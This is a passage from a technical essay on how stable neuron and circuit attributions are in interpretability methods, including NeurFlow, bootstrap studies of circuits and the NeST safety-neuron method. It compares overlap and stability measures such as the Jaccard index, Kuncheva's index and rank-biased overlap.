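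The extra computation would have been small for NeurFlow. The test at k = 190 required contributions for each target's top 190 patches. In most bootstrap samples, the new top 50 would come from those patches, so their contributions would already be available.

### Bootstrapping circuits

The most detailed bootstrap evidence comes from Méloux and colleagues, who applied it to circuits. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. There were three tasks:

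- *Indirect object*: identifying the person who receives something in a short story.
- *Subject-verb agreement*: choosing the correct verb form.
- *Greater-than*: completing a range of years with a later year.

For each combination, they drew 100 bootstrap datasets, extracted a circuit from each and calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They repeated this with newly generated datasets and with paraphrased prompts. They didn't paraphrase the agreement task because its prompts are very simple.

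| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
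| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average reported in the paper | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks because, in the paper's comparison of settings, most of the model's agreement circuits consist of a single connection, which leaves little room for variation. The reported averages also cover different tasks. On the five combinations that have all three figures, the average is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap is wider than in the reported averages.

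Resampling the same prompts changed circuits more than using new ones did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording. But for plain averages, new samples of the same size should differ at least as much as bootstrap samples do. The columns may therefore differ in something else, such as dataset size.

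The circuits' error rates suggest the same conclusion. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits for Llama Instruct gave a different answer from the full model on 69% of inputs, compared with 22% for the circuits from new datasets. The error rate was also at least 69% when the researchers varied the method's settings without resampling, so the bootstrap is unlikely to have caused the high error rate.

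Part of the instability comes from variation in scores between prompts. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. If the standard deviation equals the average, a score averaged over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of that average, so two connections near the cut-off whose scores differ by a few per cent can easily swap ranks.

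### Changing the method on fixed data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and compared seven versions of the method. They measured overlap with one of the resulting circuits, which they call the median circuit. For Llama Instruct, the lowest Jaccard index with the median circuit was 0.086 on the greater-than task and 0.071 on the indirect-object task. Other pairs of settings could agree more or less.

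The circuits are small enough to work out how many shared connections each overlap figure represents. On the indirect-object task, a circuit of nine connections shared one with the median circuit of six, giving an index of 1/(9 + 6 − 1) = 0.071. On the greater-than task, a circuit of ten shared three with a median circuit of 28. Even if all ten had been in the larger circuit, the index would have been only 10/28, or 0.36.

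The base version of Llama is a more extreme case. On the indirect-object task, one setting returned 448 connections, while the median circuit had seven. All seven were among the 448, yet the index was 0.016. Neuron-attribution studies that fix the size of the selected set avoid this problem.

For this and other reasons, the figures for circuits don't carry over directly to neurons. Circuits consist of connections, and two circuits can link the same components in different ways. GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible connections, many more than the neurons in a typical layer, and the number selected varies from run to run. Comparing NeurFlow's 14 out of 16 with the 0.561 from Méloux and colleagues therefore doesn't show that NeurFlow's averages are better. The procedure does carry over, and Méloux and colleagues recommend running it routinely with at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest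 an average index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Counting how often each member appears adds information to the average overlap. In a larger experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once, including the type of resampling, and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task. The circuits contained 464 different connections in total, of which only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A similar count for neurons would separate those that are almost always selected from the *borderline neurons*, whose scores are so close to the cut-off that a small change moves them in or out.

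### Bootstrapping the labels

Even when the set of neurons is stable, their descriptions can be unstable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the labels that automatic methods give to neurons in image networks. For a fixed neuron, the method compares its activations on a collection of images with a list of concepts, such as "signage", and returns the best match. The researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of the image collection and counted how often the method returned each label.

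They tested two labelling methods on three networks. The table gives the average share of runs in which a neuron received its most frequent label and, in brackets, the average number of labels needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.9% (3.11) | 79.2% (2.08) |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% (5.93) | 91.3% (1.34) |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% (5.61) | 27.8% (6.99) |

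NetDissect was the more stable method on ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 but by far the less stable on ConvNeXt-Base. A method's stability on one network is therefore weak evidence of its stability on another. Some of the switches may also be harmless, since a switch between near-synonyms counts as much as a switch to an unrelated concept.

Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of likely labels for each neuron, adding labels from most to least frequent until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. They also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label, but the proof treats the runs as independent trials, even though all the runs draw on one image collection. An unrepresentative collection would push every run towards the same wrong label, so it is safer to read the frequencies as a measure of how much the label depends on the particular images in the collection.

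Repeating the labelling 100 times took little time, because the networks had to process the images only once. With CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base and a list of 1,198 concepts, computing the activations took 212 seconds, and all the bootstrap runs together took another 65 seconds. With 20,000 concepts, the bootstrap runs took 349 seconds, more than the 278 seconds for the activations, because matching a neuron against a longer list takes longer.

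## Measuring overlap and correcting for chance

Researchers usually convert an overlap count, such as 14 shared neurons out of 16, into a score with a maximum of 1, but they don't all use the same formula. The table gives four common formulas for two selected sets of τ neurons each that share r neurons, where n is the number of candidate neurons in the layer.

| Measure | Formula | Score for 14 of 16 |
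|---|---|---|
| Fraction shared | r/τ | 0.875 |
| Dice index | 2r/(τ + τ) | 0.875 |
| Jaccard index | r/(2τ − r) | 0.778 |
| Hamming similarity | 1 − 2(τ − r)/n | 0.998 if n = 2,048 |

The *Dice index* is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. When the sets are the same size, it equals the fraction shared. The *F1 score*, which machine-learning papers use to compare predictions with correct answers, also equals this fraction. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the new set that is also in the baseline set) and recall (the share of the baseline set that is also in the new one), and here both are r/τ.

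The Jaccard index is lower because every replacement adds a neuron to the denominator. If two sets share 14 neurons and each has two that the other lacks, the denominator is 18. *Hamming similarity* is the share of all candidates that are either in both sets or in neither. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, two 16-neuron sets with nothing in common would still score 0.984.

The same result can therefore appear as "87.5% shared", "Jaccard 0.78" or "99.8% agreement". It passes a threshold of 0.8 on the Dice index but fails it on the Jaccard index. Statisticians have the same problem in feature selection, which means choosing the variables a predictive model should use. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, counted at least 15 stability measures in that field. They repeat an earlier warning that researchers with so many options may come to favour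 the one that makes their algorithm look most stable.

Dice (D) and Jaccard (J) scores are easy to convert into each other:

$$D = \frac{2J}{1+J}, \qquad J = \frac{D}{2-D}$$

Converting overlap to a Jaccard index is exact for a single pair of sets but approximate for averages. If one target keeps all 16 neurons and another keeps 12, the average overlap is 14, which converts to a Jaccard index of 0.778, but the average of the two Jaccard indices is 0.80.

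Cao and colleagues report their test of k as a count, but use F1 to compare NeurFlow with NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT, two methods for finding the neurons most important to the network's final output. On ResNet50, NeurFlow's F1 score was 0.72 with NeuronMCT and 0.49 with NeuCEPT. On GoogLeNet, the scores were 0.79 and 0.56. For sets of 16, an F1 of 0.72 means about 11.5 shared neurons, and 0.49 means fewer than eight. The lowest average in the test of k corresponds to an F1 of 0.875. Switching methods therefore seems to change the selection more than changing k does, although the two experiments cover different targets.

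All four measures don't account for the order of the neurons, the size and sign of their scores, or any similarity between different neurons. Because NeurFlow selects by absolute score, a neuron that raises the target at k = 50 and lowers it at k = 190 still counts as shared.

### How much overlap chance produces

Two random sets usually share some neurons as well, at least in a narrow layer. To see how many, fix set A and draw the τ neurons of set B at random. Each neuron in B has a probability of τ/n of also being in A, so the expected overlap is

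$$\tau \times \frac{\tau}{n} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}$$

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, subtracts this amount from the observed overlap and divides by the largest possible excess over chance:

$$I = \frac{r - \tau^2/n}{\tau - \tau^2/n} = \frac{rn - \tau^2}{\tau(n-\tau)}$$

Identical sets score 1, random sets score 0 on average, and sets that share fewer neurons than expected by chance score between −1 and 0. The table shows the index for an overlap of 14 out of 16 neurons in layers of three widths.

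| Candidate neurons (n) | Share selected | Expected by chance | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.8% | 0.125 | 0.874 |
| 64 | 25% | 4 | 0.833 |
| 24 | 67% | 10.7 | 0.625 |

With 24 candidates, two sets of 16 must share at least eight neurons, because only eight candidates lie outside each set. In the four-neuron toy example, the two selected sets have two neurons each and share one. The overlap expected by chance is also 2²/4 = 1, so the index is 0.

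Rearranging the formula shows what the correction depends on:

$$I = 1 - \frac{1 - r/\tau}{1 - \tau/n}$$

The correction divides the fraction of selected neurons that changed by the fraction of the layer that the method did not select. If the method selects 1% of the layer, the correction increases the measured change by about 1%. If it selects half, the measured change doubles. The correction therefore matters mainly in narrow layers or when the method selects many neurons. The main blocks of ResNet50 output between 256 and 2,048 feature maps, so when 14 of 16 neurons are shared, the index lies between 0.867 and 0.874, close to the uncorrected 0.875.

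Correcting for chance matters more when researchers compare different cut-offs. Kuncheva compared ten random orderings of the same features and found that the average Jaccard index rose with the number of features kept, while the corrected index stayed near zero. Chance had a smaller effect in the coding study *RACE*. With ten problems, its Jaccard index was 0.58 for the top 1% of feed-forward neurons and 0.67 for the top 10%, equivalent to Dice scores of about 0.73 and 0.80. The correction lowers the second score to 0.78, so chance accounts for a little over a quarter of the larger set's apparent advantage.

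### Stricter baselines

Kuncheva's calculation treats every neuron as equally likely to be selected, which probably favours the attribution method too much. Some feature maps respond strongly to nearly every image of a class and could rank high for many different targets. If only 64 of a layer's 2,048 neurons ever score high, a realistic estimate of the overlap expected by chance is 4 neurons, not the 0.125 that Kuncheva's calculation gives.

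A researcher can measure a baseline overlap by comparing the sets of neurons selected for unrelated targets in the same layer. If those sets share 10 of their 16 neurons on average, replacing τ²/n with 10 turns an overlap of 14 into (14 − 10)/(16 − 10) = 0.67. This baseline tests whether the agreement is specific to the target, whereas the usual one only tests whether it is better than a random draw.

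The same substitution can also account for nested samples. In the earlier layer of 1,024 meaningless neurons, nesting alone produced an overlap with the k = 50 set of about nine neurons at k = 60 and two at k = 190. With these values as baselines, ResNet50's average overlaps of 15.6 and 14.0 give corrected scores of 0.94 and 0.86, compared with 0.97 and 0.87 under Kuncheva's own baseline.

### Testing against chance

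The expected overlap is an average, and random sets sometimes share more. The *hypergeometric distribution* gives the probability that two random sets share exactly j neurons:

$$P(R = j) = \frac{\binom{\tau}{j}\binom{n-\tau}{\tau-j}}{\binom{n}{\tau}}$$

The denominator is the number of possible sets B, and the numerator is the number of those that contain j neurons from A and τ − j from outside it. Summing these probabilities over j from the observed overlap up to τ gives a p-value, the probability of at least that much overlap by chance.

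For an overlap of 14 of 16 neurons, the p-value is about 0.005 in a layer of 24 neurons, 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a layer of 64, and below 10⁻³⁰ in a layer of 2,048. Much smaller overlaps would also pass the test, so these p-values are weaker evidence of stability than they appear. The next table shows the smallest overlap with a p-value below 0.05.

| Candidate neurons (n) | Smallest significant overlap | p-value | Kuncheva's index at that overlap |
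|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2 of 16 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 8 of 16 | 0.012 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 13 of 16 | 0.047 | 0.44 |

In the widest layer, a method could replace 14 of its 16 selected neurons between runs and the overlap would still be well above chance. The test also rejects a hypothesis that was never plausible, namely that the two selected sets are unrelated. Both runs apply the same formula to the same network, and in a nested comparison they also share patches. The test is more useful when the sets could plausibly be unrelated, as with two attribution methods that score neurons in different ways.

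### More than two sets

A bootstrap analysis produces a hundred or more selected sets. One way to summarise them is to average Kuncheva's index over all pairs, but the index requires every set to be the same size. Nogueira and colleagues proposed a measure without this restriction. For M sets drawn from n neurons, let p_i be the share of sets that contain neuron i, and let τ̄ be the average set size. The measure is

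$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2}{\frac{\bar\tau}{n}\left(1 - \frac{\bar\tau}{n}\right)}, \qquad s_i^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The variance s_i² is zero for a neuron in every set or in none, and largest for a neuron in half of them. The numerator averages this variance over all candidate neurons, and the denominator is the average expected for random sets of the same sizes.

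Nogueira and colleagues built the measure to satisfy five requirements:

- It must work for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes.
- It must fall whenever the neurons' selection varies more.
- Its limits must not depend on the number of candidates or the number selected.
- It must reach its maximum when all the sets are identical, and only then.
- Its expected value must be constant, in this case zero, for random sets.

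None of the 15 earlier measures met all five criteria. The Jaccard and Dice indices failed only the last, and Kuncheva's index failed only the first.

When all the sets are the same size, the measure equals the average of Kuncheva's index over all pairs of sets. In the toy example, the four values of k select A and B three times, then A and C once. Neurons A and D have no variance, while B and C each have a variance of (4/3) × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.25. The numerator is therefore 0.5/4 = 0.125 and the denominator is 0.25, so the measure is 0.5. Of the six pairs of sets, three are identical and score 1 on Kuncheva's index, and three share one neuron and score 0, so the average is also 0.5.

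The formula uses only how often each neuron appears, so it is faster than comparing the circuits pair by pair. The 330 circuits that Méloux and colleagues collected for one task would make 54,285 pairs.

The measure is the same as Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between raters such as doctors making diagnoses, if each run is treated as a rater that sorts the neurons into selected and not selected. In an earlier paper, *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection*, Nogueira and Brown (2016) found that the Pearson correlation had all the properties they then required. If each set is written as a column with a 1 for every selected neuron and a 0 for every other neuron, the correlation between two sets of equal size equals Kuncheva's index.

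Nogueira and colleagues also derived confidence intervals and a test for whether two selection methods differ in stability. Both assume that the sets come from independent samples. Applying the formula to NeurFlow's eleven nested sets would validly describe them, but the confidence interval would have no clear meaning.

Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues (2020) used the measure to compare methods for finding relevant microbes in *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results*. They simulated 100 independent datasets for each of 176 scenarios. The lasso, one of the methods compared, is a regression technique that removes variables by setting their coefficients to zero. The number it keeps can differ between datasets, so Kuncheva's index would have been undefined for many comparisons between the selected sets. The lasso's average stability across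 the easier scenarios was 0.44, compared with 0.76 for a version designed for data made up of proportions.

### Order and size of scores

Attribution methods produce a score for every neuron, and reducing the scores to a set discards information. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Quantify the Stability of Feature Selection*, Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell (2024) distinguish three kinds of output that a researcher can compare: a ranking of all candidates, a ranked list of the top ones, and an unranked set of the top ones.

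For full rankings, a common choice is *Spearman's rank correlation*. If d_i is the difference between neuron i's two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rho is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho to Measure the Stability*, proved that it is the natural stability measure when researchers combine several rankings by averaging each item's rank. For NeurFlow, the ranking should use absolute scores.

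But Spearman's correlation can be a poor guide to how much two short selected sets overlap. Suppose that in a layer of 2,048 neurons, the top 16 trade places with the next 16, and all other ranks stay the same. The two selected sets share no neurons, yet the correlation is 0.99999. If instead the top 16 keep their ranks and the other 2,032 neurons are randomly reordered, the selected sets are identical and the correlation is about 0.02.

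Alaiz-Rodríguez and Parnell argue that differences near the top of a ranking should count more. They give each rank a weight that decreases down the list, then compare the distributions of weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart probability distributions are. Their method covers all three kinds of output. For a full ranking of 2,048 neurons, however, the weights decrease so slowly that the top 16 neurons have only 2.7% of the total. Their version for ranked top lists would suit neuron attribution better.

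*Rank-biased overlap* puts far more weight on the top. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, introduced it for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items, such as results from two search engines. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, set out the calculation:

1. For each depth d, count the items that appear in the top d of both lists.
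2. Divide this count by d to get the agreement A_d.
3. Take a weighted average of the agreements, with weights that shrink by a factor of p at each step.

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

The *persistence* p lies between 0 and 1. With p = 0.9, the first 16 depths have 81% of the weight.

Rank-biased overlap can reveal changes in order that set measures miss. Suppose two runs rank a layer identically, except that the top four neurons are in reverse order. With τ = 16, the selected sets are the same, so every set measure is 1. The agreement is 0 at depths 1 and 2, two thirds at depth 3, and 1 from depth 4 onwards. Rank-biased overlap is 0.78 with p = 0.9 and 0.21 with p = 0.5. Researchers who report this measure have to state p as well, and should choose it before seeing the result.

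Such a reversal has little effect on which neurons NeurFlow explores, because the method makes every selected neuron a target in the next step. It matters much more to a researcher who inspects only the top three neurons in the list or claims to have found the most important one.

Neither rank measure includes the size of the gaps between scores. A *score-weighted overlap* does. One simple version divides each neuron's absolute score by the total for the layer, giving shares w_i in one run and w′_i in the other, and adds up the smaller of the two shares for each neuron:

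$$O_w = \sum_i \min(w_i, w'_i)$$

In the toy example, this gives 0.93 for k = 3 and k = 4, even though half of the selected set changes and Kuncheva's index is 0. The shares shift only slightly, but enough for B and C to swap places.

Score-weighted overlap needs its own correction for chance, because even unrelated scores overlap substantially by this measure. If the scores in a wide layer are independent noise from a normal distribution with mean zero, the expected overlap between two runs is about 0.59. Repeatedly shuffling one run's scores among the neurons and recomputing the overlap gives a suitable baseline for real data.

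Ties can also distort rank measures. NeurFlow's formula gives a neuron a score of exactly zero if its feature map stays at zero on all k patches, so a layer may contain many tied neurons. If the code sorts tied neurons by index, they appear in the same order in both rankings, which creates artificial agreement. Corsi and Urbano observed this effect when they broke ties between documents by identifier. The results differed from those with random tie-breaking by enough to show at two decimal places in 10% of comparisons between real search rankings and 66% of comparisons between synthetic ones. One of their solutions is to average the agreement over every possible order of the tied items. Neurons with a score of zero are far down the ranking, so they should affect Spearman's correlation much more than rank-biased overlap.

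### Near-duplicate neurons

Sometimes a neuron drops out of the selected set and one with almost the same behaviour replaces it. Cao and colleagues note that several neurons may capture the same visual feature, and NeurFlow later groups neurons for this reason. If one neuron that responds to pink petals replaces another, the explanation hardly changes, but the overlap falls by one.

Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, proposed measures that give credit for such swaps. The researcher first chooses a similarity measure and a threshold θ, for example a correlation of 0.9. The procedure then pairs neurons found only in set A with sufficiently similar neurons found only in set B, using each neuron at most once. If m is the largest possible number of pairs, the adjusted score for sets of equal size is

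$$I_{\text{adj}} = \frac{r + m - E[r+m]}{\tau - E[r+m]}$$

The expected value E[r + m] depends on which neurons resemble each other, so it has no general formula. Bommert and Rahnenführer estimate it by drawing many random pairs of sets and averaging the adjusted overlap.

Consider an invented layer of 64 neurons made up of 32 near-identical pairs. Two random sets of 16 share four neurons on average and have another 2.3 near-duplicate swaps, so the expected value is 6.3. If two real selections share 14 neurons, the result depends on the other two:

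| Replacements that are near-duplicates | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.79 |
| One | 0.90 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Kuncheva's index is 0.83 in all three cases. The adjusted score is below 0.83 when neither replacement is a near-duplicate, because it also corrects for the greater agreement expected by chance.

Matching each neuron only once prevents inflated scores. An older measure allowed several neurons in one set to match the same neuron in the other. When Bommert and Rahnenführer compared all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features, the older measure often gave higher values than theirs to pairs that already scored well.

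Two neurons can have nearly the same activations but opposite effects on the target, because the weights that connect them to it have different signs. Comparing their contributions across a broad set of patches would reveal this difference, which a similarity measure based on activations alone would miss. The adjustment works only for one-to-one replacements. If two neurons jointly take over the role of a third, every measure described here counts this as a change. Bommert and Rahnenführer leave such equivalent sets outside the scope of their paper.

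### Which measure suits which claim

Every report should include the raw overlap, τ and n, because readers can calculate the fraction shared, the Jaccard index and Kuncheva's index from them. Other claims need additional data or a different measure.

| Claim | Suitable measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Most selected neurons stay the same | Fraction shared or Jaccard index | The name of the measure and the spread across targets |
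| One layer or cut-off is more stable than another | Kuncheva's index | The share of neurons selected |
| The agreement is specific to this target | Overlap corrected with sets from unrelated targets | How the other targets were chosen |
| Two methods agree more than random selection would | Hypergeometric test | The overlap itself |
| The selection is stable across many samples | The measure of Nogueira and colleagues | The number of samples and a confidence interval, if they are independent |
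| The top neurons keep their order | Rank-biased overlap | The persistence p |
| The ranking of the whole layer is stable | Spearman's correlation | The treatment of ties |
| The contributions barely change | Score-weighted overlap | The value for shuffled scores |
| The selected neurons have the same roles, even if some are different | Overlap adjusted for similar neurons | The similarity measure and threshold θ |

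## Reading an overlap figure

Cao and colleagues summarize their test by writing that "the overlap ratio is always at least 14/16". "Always" refers to the tested values of k, one of which is the baseline compared with itself. Every figure in the table is an average over the 50 target neurons, so the statement doesn't apply to each neuron individually.

### What an average of 14 allows

Fifty targets with 16 selected neurons each have 800 places to fill. An average overlap of 14.0 means that 100 of those places changed hands. The invented cases below spread these changes over the targets in different ways:

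| Overlaps of the 50 targets | Average | Lowest | Margin of error for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 14 | 14.0 | 14 | 0 |
| 25 at 16, 25 at 12 | 14.0 | 12 | ±0.6 |
| 40 at 16, 10 at 6 | 14.0 | 6 | ±1.1 |

In the last case, a researcher studying one of the ten unstable targets would get a largely different explanation at k = 190.

The average does limit how common such failures can be. With 100 changed places in total, at most 12 targets can have lost half or more of their selected set. For GoogLeNet, whose lowest average is 14.9, the limit is six targets. These are worst cases, and the true numbers may well be zero.

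The targets were a random sample of neurons, and the last column of the table gives approximate 95% margins for the average over all the neurons they were drawn from. The margin depends on the spread between targets, so a reader who has only the average can't calculate it.

The same ambiguity arises when a researcher analyses one target many times on resampled data. Nogueira and colleagues prove that the average overlap between pairs of runs equals the average set size minus the sum of the neurons' selection variances. For sets of 16, an average overlap of 14 therefore means that the variances add up to 2. The overlap can average 14 if 12 neurons appear in every run and the other four places are filled from a group of eight, each appearing in half of the runs. But pairs of runs also share about 14.1 neurons on average if each run drops one of 16 regular neurons at random and replaces it with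 a neuron that no other run selects. The researcher can name eight unreliable neurons in the first case, whereas in the second all 16 regular neurons are equally reliable, each appearing in about 94% of runs.

### A high level with a downward trend

If the selected set were independent of k, the overlap would stay constant as k moved away from the baseline. On ResNet50 it falls from 15.6 at k = 60 to 14.0 at k = 170 and k = 190, so the average number of lost neurons grows from 0.4 to 2.0. On GoogLeNet the overlap stays near 15, and the average number of lost neurons grows only from 0.5 to 1.1. Overlap is high for both networks, but ResNet50's selection depends weakly on k.

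The choice of targets is unlikely to explain an average drop of 1.6 neurons. Suppose that Cao and colleagues used the same 50 targets throughout, and that no target overlaps more with the baseline at k = 190 than at k = 60. Each target's overlap then falls by between 0 and 16 neurons. Even with the widest spread possible for an average of 1.6, the drop would be more than twice its standard error.

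ResNet50's loss of overlap seems to depend on the ratio between the two values of k being compared. Lowering k from 50 to 30 reduces the overlap by 1.1 neurons. Raising k by the same factor, to 83, should also reduce it by about 1.1, judging by the figures for 70 and 90. A change of 20 patches therefore affects the overlap much more at k = 30 than at k = 170, so a test that changes k in equal steps makes most of its comparisons where the overlap changes little.

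The flat stretch at the end of the ResNet50 row is also easy to misread. The sets at k = 170 and k = 190 each share 14.0 neurons with the baseline on average, but not necessarily the same ones. The two sets could share as few as 12 neurons with each other by the bound derived earlier, although they probably share many more, since 170 of the 190 patches are the same.

A downward trend can have two causes. In nested samples, sampling noise alone produces one. A real difference between strongly and weakly activating patches produces one too, as in the toy example. To separate the two causes, a researcher could take a target's top 190 patches and divide them into halves in two ways:

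- *Alternating.* Odd-ranked patches go into one half and even-ranked patches into the other. Both halves activate the target about equally strongly, so their selected sets should differ mainly because of noise.
- *By strength.* The top 95 patches go into one half and the next 95 into the other. Their selected sets differ because of noise and because of the strength of activation.

If the alternating halves share 14 neurons and the halves divided by strength share 10, the difference of four neurons is an estimate of the effect of strength. As in other resampling tests, the researcher should keep all crops of a photograph in the same alternating half where possible.

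### Which neurons change

Two lost neurons can be a trivial change or a serious one. Consider two invented targets, each with an overlap of 14 between k = 50 and k = 190:

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the lost neurons at k = 50 | 15 and 16 | 2 and 7 |
| Their ranks at k = 190 | 18 and 17 | 40 and 25 |
| Their share of the selected set's total score at k = 50 | 3% | 21% |

Target X lost two neurons from near the bottom of its list. Target Y lost its second most important neuron, which fell to rank 40. Anyone who runs an overlap check already has these figures, because the method ranks all the neurons before it cuts the list. NeurFlow selects neurons by absolute score, so its shares should use absolute scores too.

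A shrinking score gap between the last neuron selected and the first one left out can be an early sign that the selection will change. In the toy example, the gap between second and third place shrinks from 25% of the total score at k = 1 to 17% and then 3%, before B and C swap places at k = 4.

A neuron near the cut-off can still be important. When neuron B is about to lose its place at k = 3, it has 24% of the total score, and it is borderline because C has nearly as much. If the scores fall slowly around the cut-off, the list ends at an arbitrary point among neurons of similar importance, so changes in borderline neurons can still matter.

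Whether a gap is small depends on how much the scores vary. If c is the midpoint between the last selected score and the first rejected one, and σ_i is the standard deviation of neuron i's score over bootstrap samples, then the neuron's margin is

$$m_i = \frac{|T_i| - c}{\sigma_i}$$

A neuron with a margin between about −2 and 2 is borderline. If all the neurons that enter or leave the selection between k = 50 and k = 190 have small margins, changing k alters the selection no more than sampling noise might. If a neuron with a margin of 6 drops out, there must be another explanation, probably that it matters on the strongest patches but not on the rest.

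Méloux and colleagues found that the Jaccard indices between bootstrap circuits in GPT-2 small sometimes fell into separate clusters. This could mean that several distinct circuits explain the same behaviour, or that a few borderline connections keep entering and leaving a single circuit. The researchers could not rule out either explanation. They suggest that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core with a fluctuating periphery.

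### Borderline neurons in NeST

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, attribute most of the instability they found to borderline neurons. Their method makes language models refuse harmful requests by retraining only a small number of "safety neurons". To find them, it records each feed-forward neuron's strongest activation on every prompt, then trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Each neuron's score is its weight in the probe. The method standardises the weights within each layer and, in the main experiments, keeps neurons more than three standard deviations above the average. The score measures how well a neuron separates the prompts, not what it contributes to the output, but the method ends with a cut-off, like NeurFlow.

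When Behrouzi and colleagues changed only the random seed used to train the probe, the selected sets had an average Jaccard index of 76.8% across ten models, ranging from 63.3% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90.5% for Llama-3.2-1B. Two sets of equal size with an index of 76.8% share about 87% of their neurons, which is close to NeurFlow's 14 out of 16. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to "near-threshold or redundant neurons", but they don't report the scores of the neurons that changed, so this explanation remains untested.

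It is plausible, however. If the standardised weights followed a normal distribution, many of the selected neurons would lie just above the selection threshold, so very small differences in the weights would change which neurons were selected. A correlation of 0.995 between two runs would then give a Jaccard index of about 0.77, and a correlation of 0.985 would give 0.63, the figure for the least stable model.

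The explanation that only borderline neurons change is less reassuring if most of the selected neurons are borderline. Under the same assumption of a normal distribution, about 64% of them would score between 3 and 3.3. Real weights may have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which would put a larger share of the selected neurons well above the cutoff.

Three comparisons would test the explanation:

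1. *Scores.* Find the neurons that one seed selects and another doesn't, and look up their scores in both runs. If they are borderline, they should score slightly above 3 in one run and slightly below in the other. With a correlation of 0.995 and normal weights, almost every neuron above 3.3 in one run would be above 3 in the other.
2. *Near-duplicates.* Check whether each lost neuron resembles one that replaced it. A probe can divide weight between two similar neurons in many ways, so a redundant neuron could fall from a score of 6 to 1 without any loss of information. Such a neuron would fail the first test but pass this one. Behrouzi and colleagues already compare activation patterns when they group the safety neurons for training.
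3. *Consequences.* Retrain the model once with each seed's selected set. If the neurons that change are unimportant, both models should refuse harmful requests equally well.

An experiment with the cut-off suggests that neurons near it matter. Behrouzi and colleagues measured how often prompts designed to get around a model's safety training still produced a harmful answer. The average was 0.54% with a cut-off of two standard deviations, 1.1% with three and 3.7% with four. Excluding the neurons between three and four therefore made the method less effective. But a higher cut-off also leaves fewer parameters to train, so the result doesn't prove that those particular neurons were necessary.

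Replacing the collection of harmful prompts changed the selection less than changing the seed did. The average index was 90.2%, and was higher than the seed figure for nine of the ten models. Behrouzi and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons respond to harmfulness in general. But they kept the harmless prompts and the probe's configuration fixed. If that configuration includes the seed, both probes may have started from the same random weights, which would make them more alike whatever the prompts. Changing the seed and the harmful prompts together would show how much of the 90.2% remains.

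### Two proposed cut-offs

The literature contains two cut-offs for judging whether an overlap is high enough, an average Jaccard index of 0.8 and a value of 0.5 on Kuncheva's index. For two sets of 16 neurons from a layer of 2,048, a Jaccard index of 0.8 corresponds to 14.2 shared neurons, while 0.5 on Kuncheva's index corresponds to only 8.1. A method could therefore replace almost half of its selected neurons and still pass the Kuncheva cut-off.

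The figure of 0.5 comes from an experiment with a different purpose. Kuncheva ran a feature-selection algorithm ten times on each of ten datasets and compared two ways of choosing the final features, which were to combine the rankings from all ten runs or to keep only the run with the lowest error. Combining tended to work better when the index was at least 0.5, and keeping one run when it was lower. Eight of the ten datasets fitted this pattern in each of two versions of the experiment. Kuncheva called the work exploratory and thought it too early to generalise.

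The 0.5 threshold began as a rule for choosing between two sets of features and later became a quality standard. In *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery*, a study of genes that might indicate cancer, Colombelli, Kowalski and Recamonde-Mendoza (2021) write that Kuncheva proposed 0.5 as the mark of high stability. The original experiment does not show that a researcher can trust the individual members of a set at that level.

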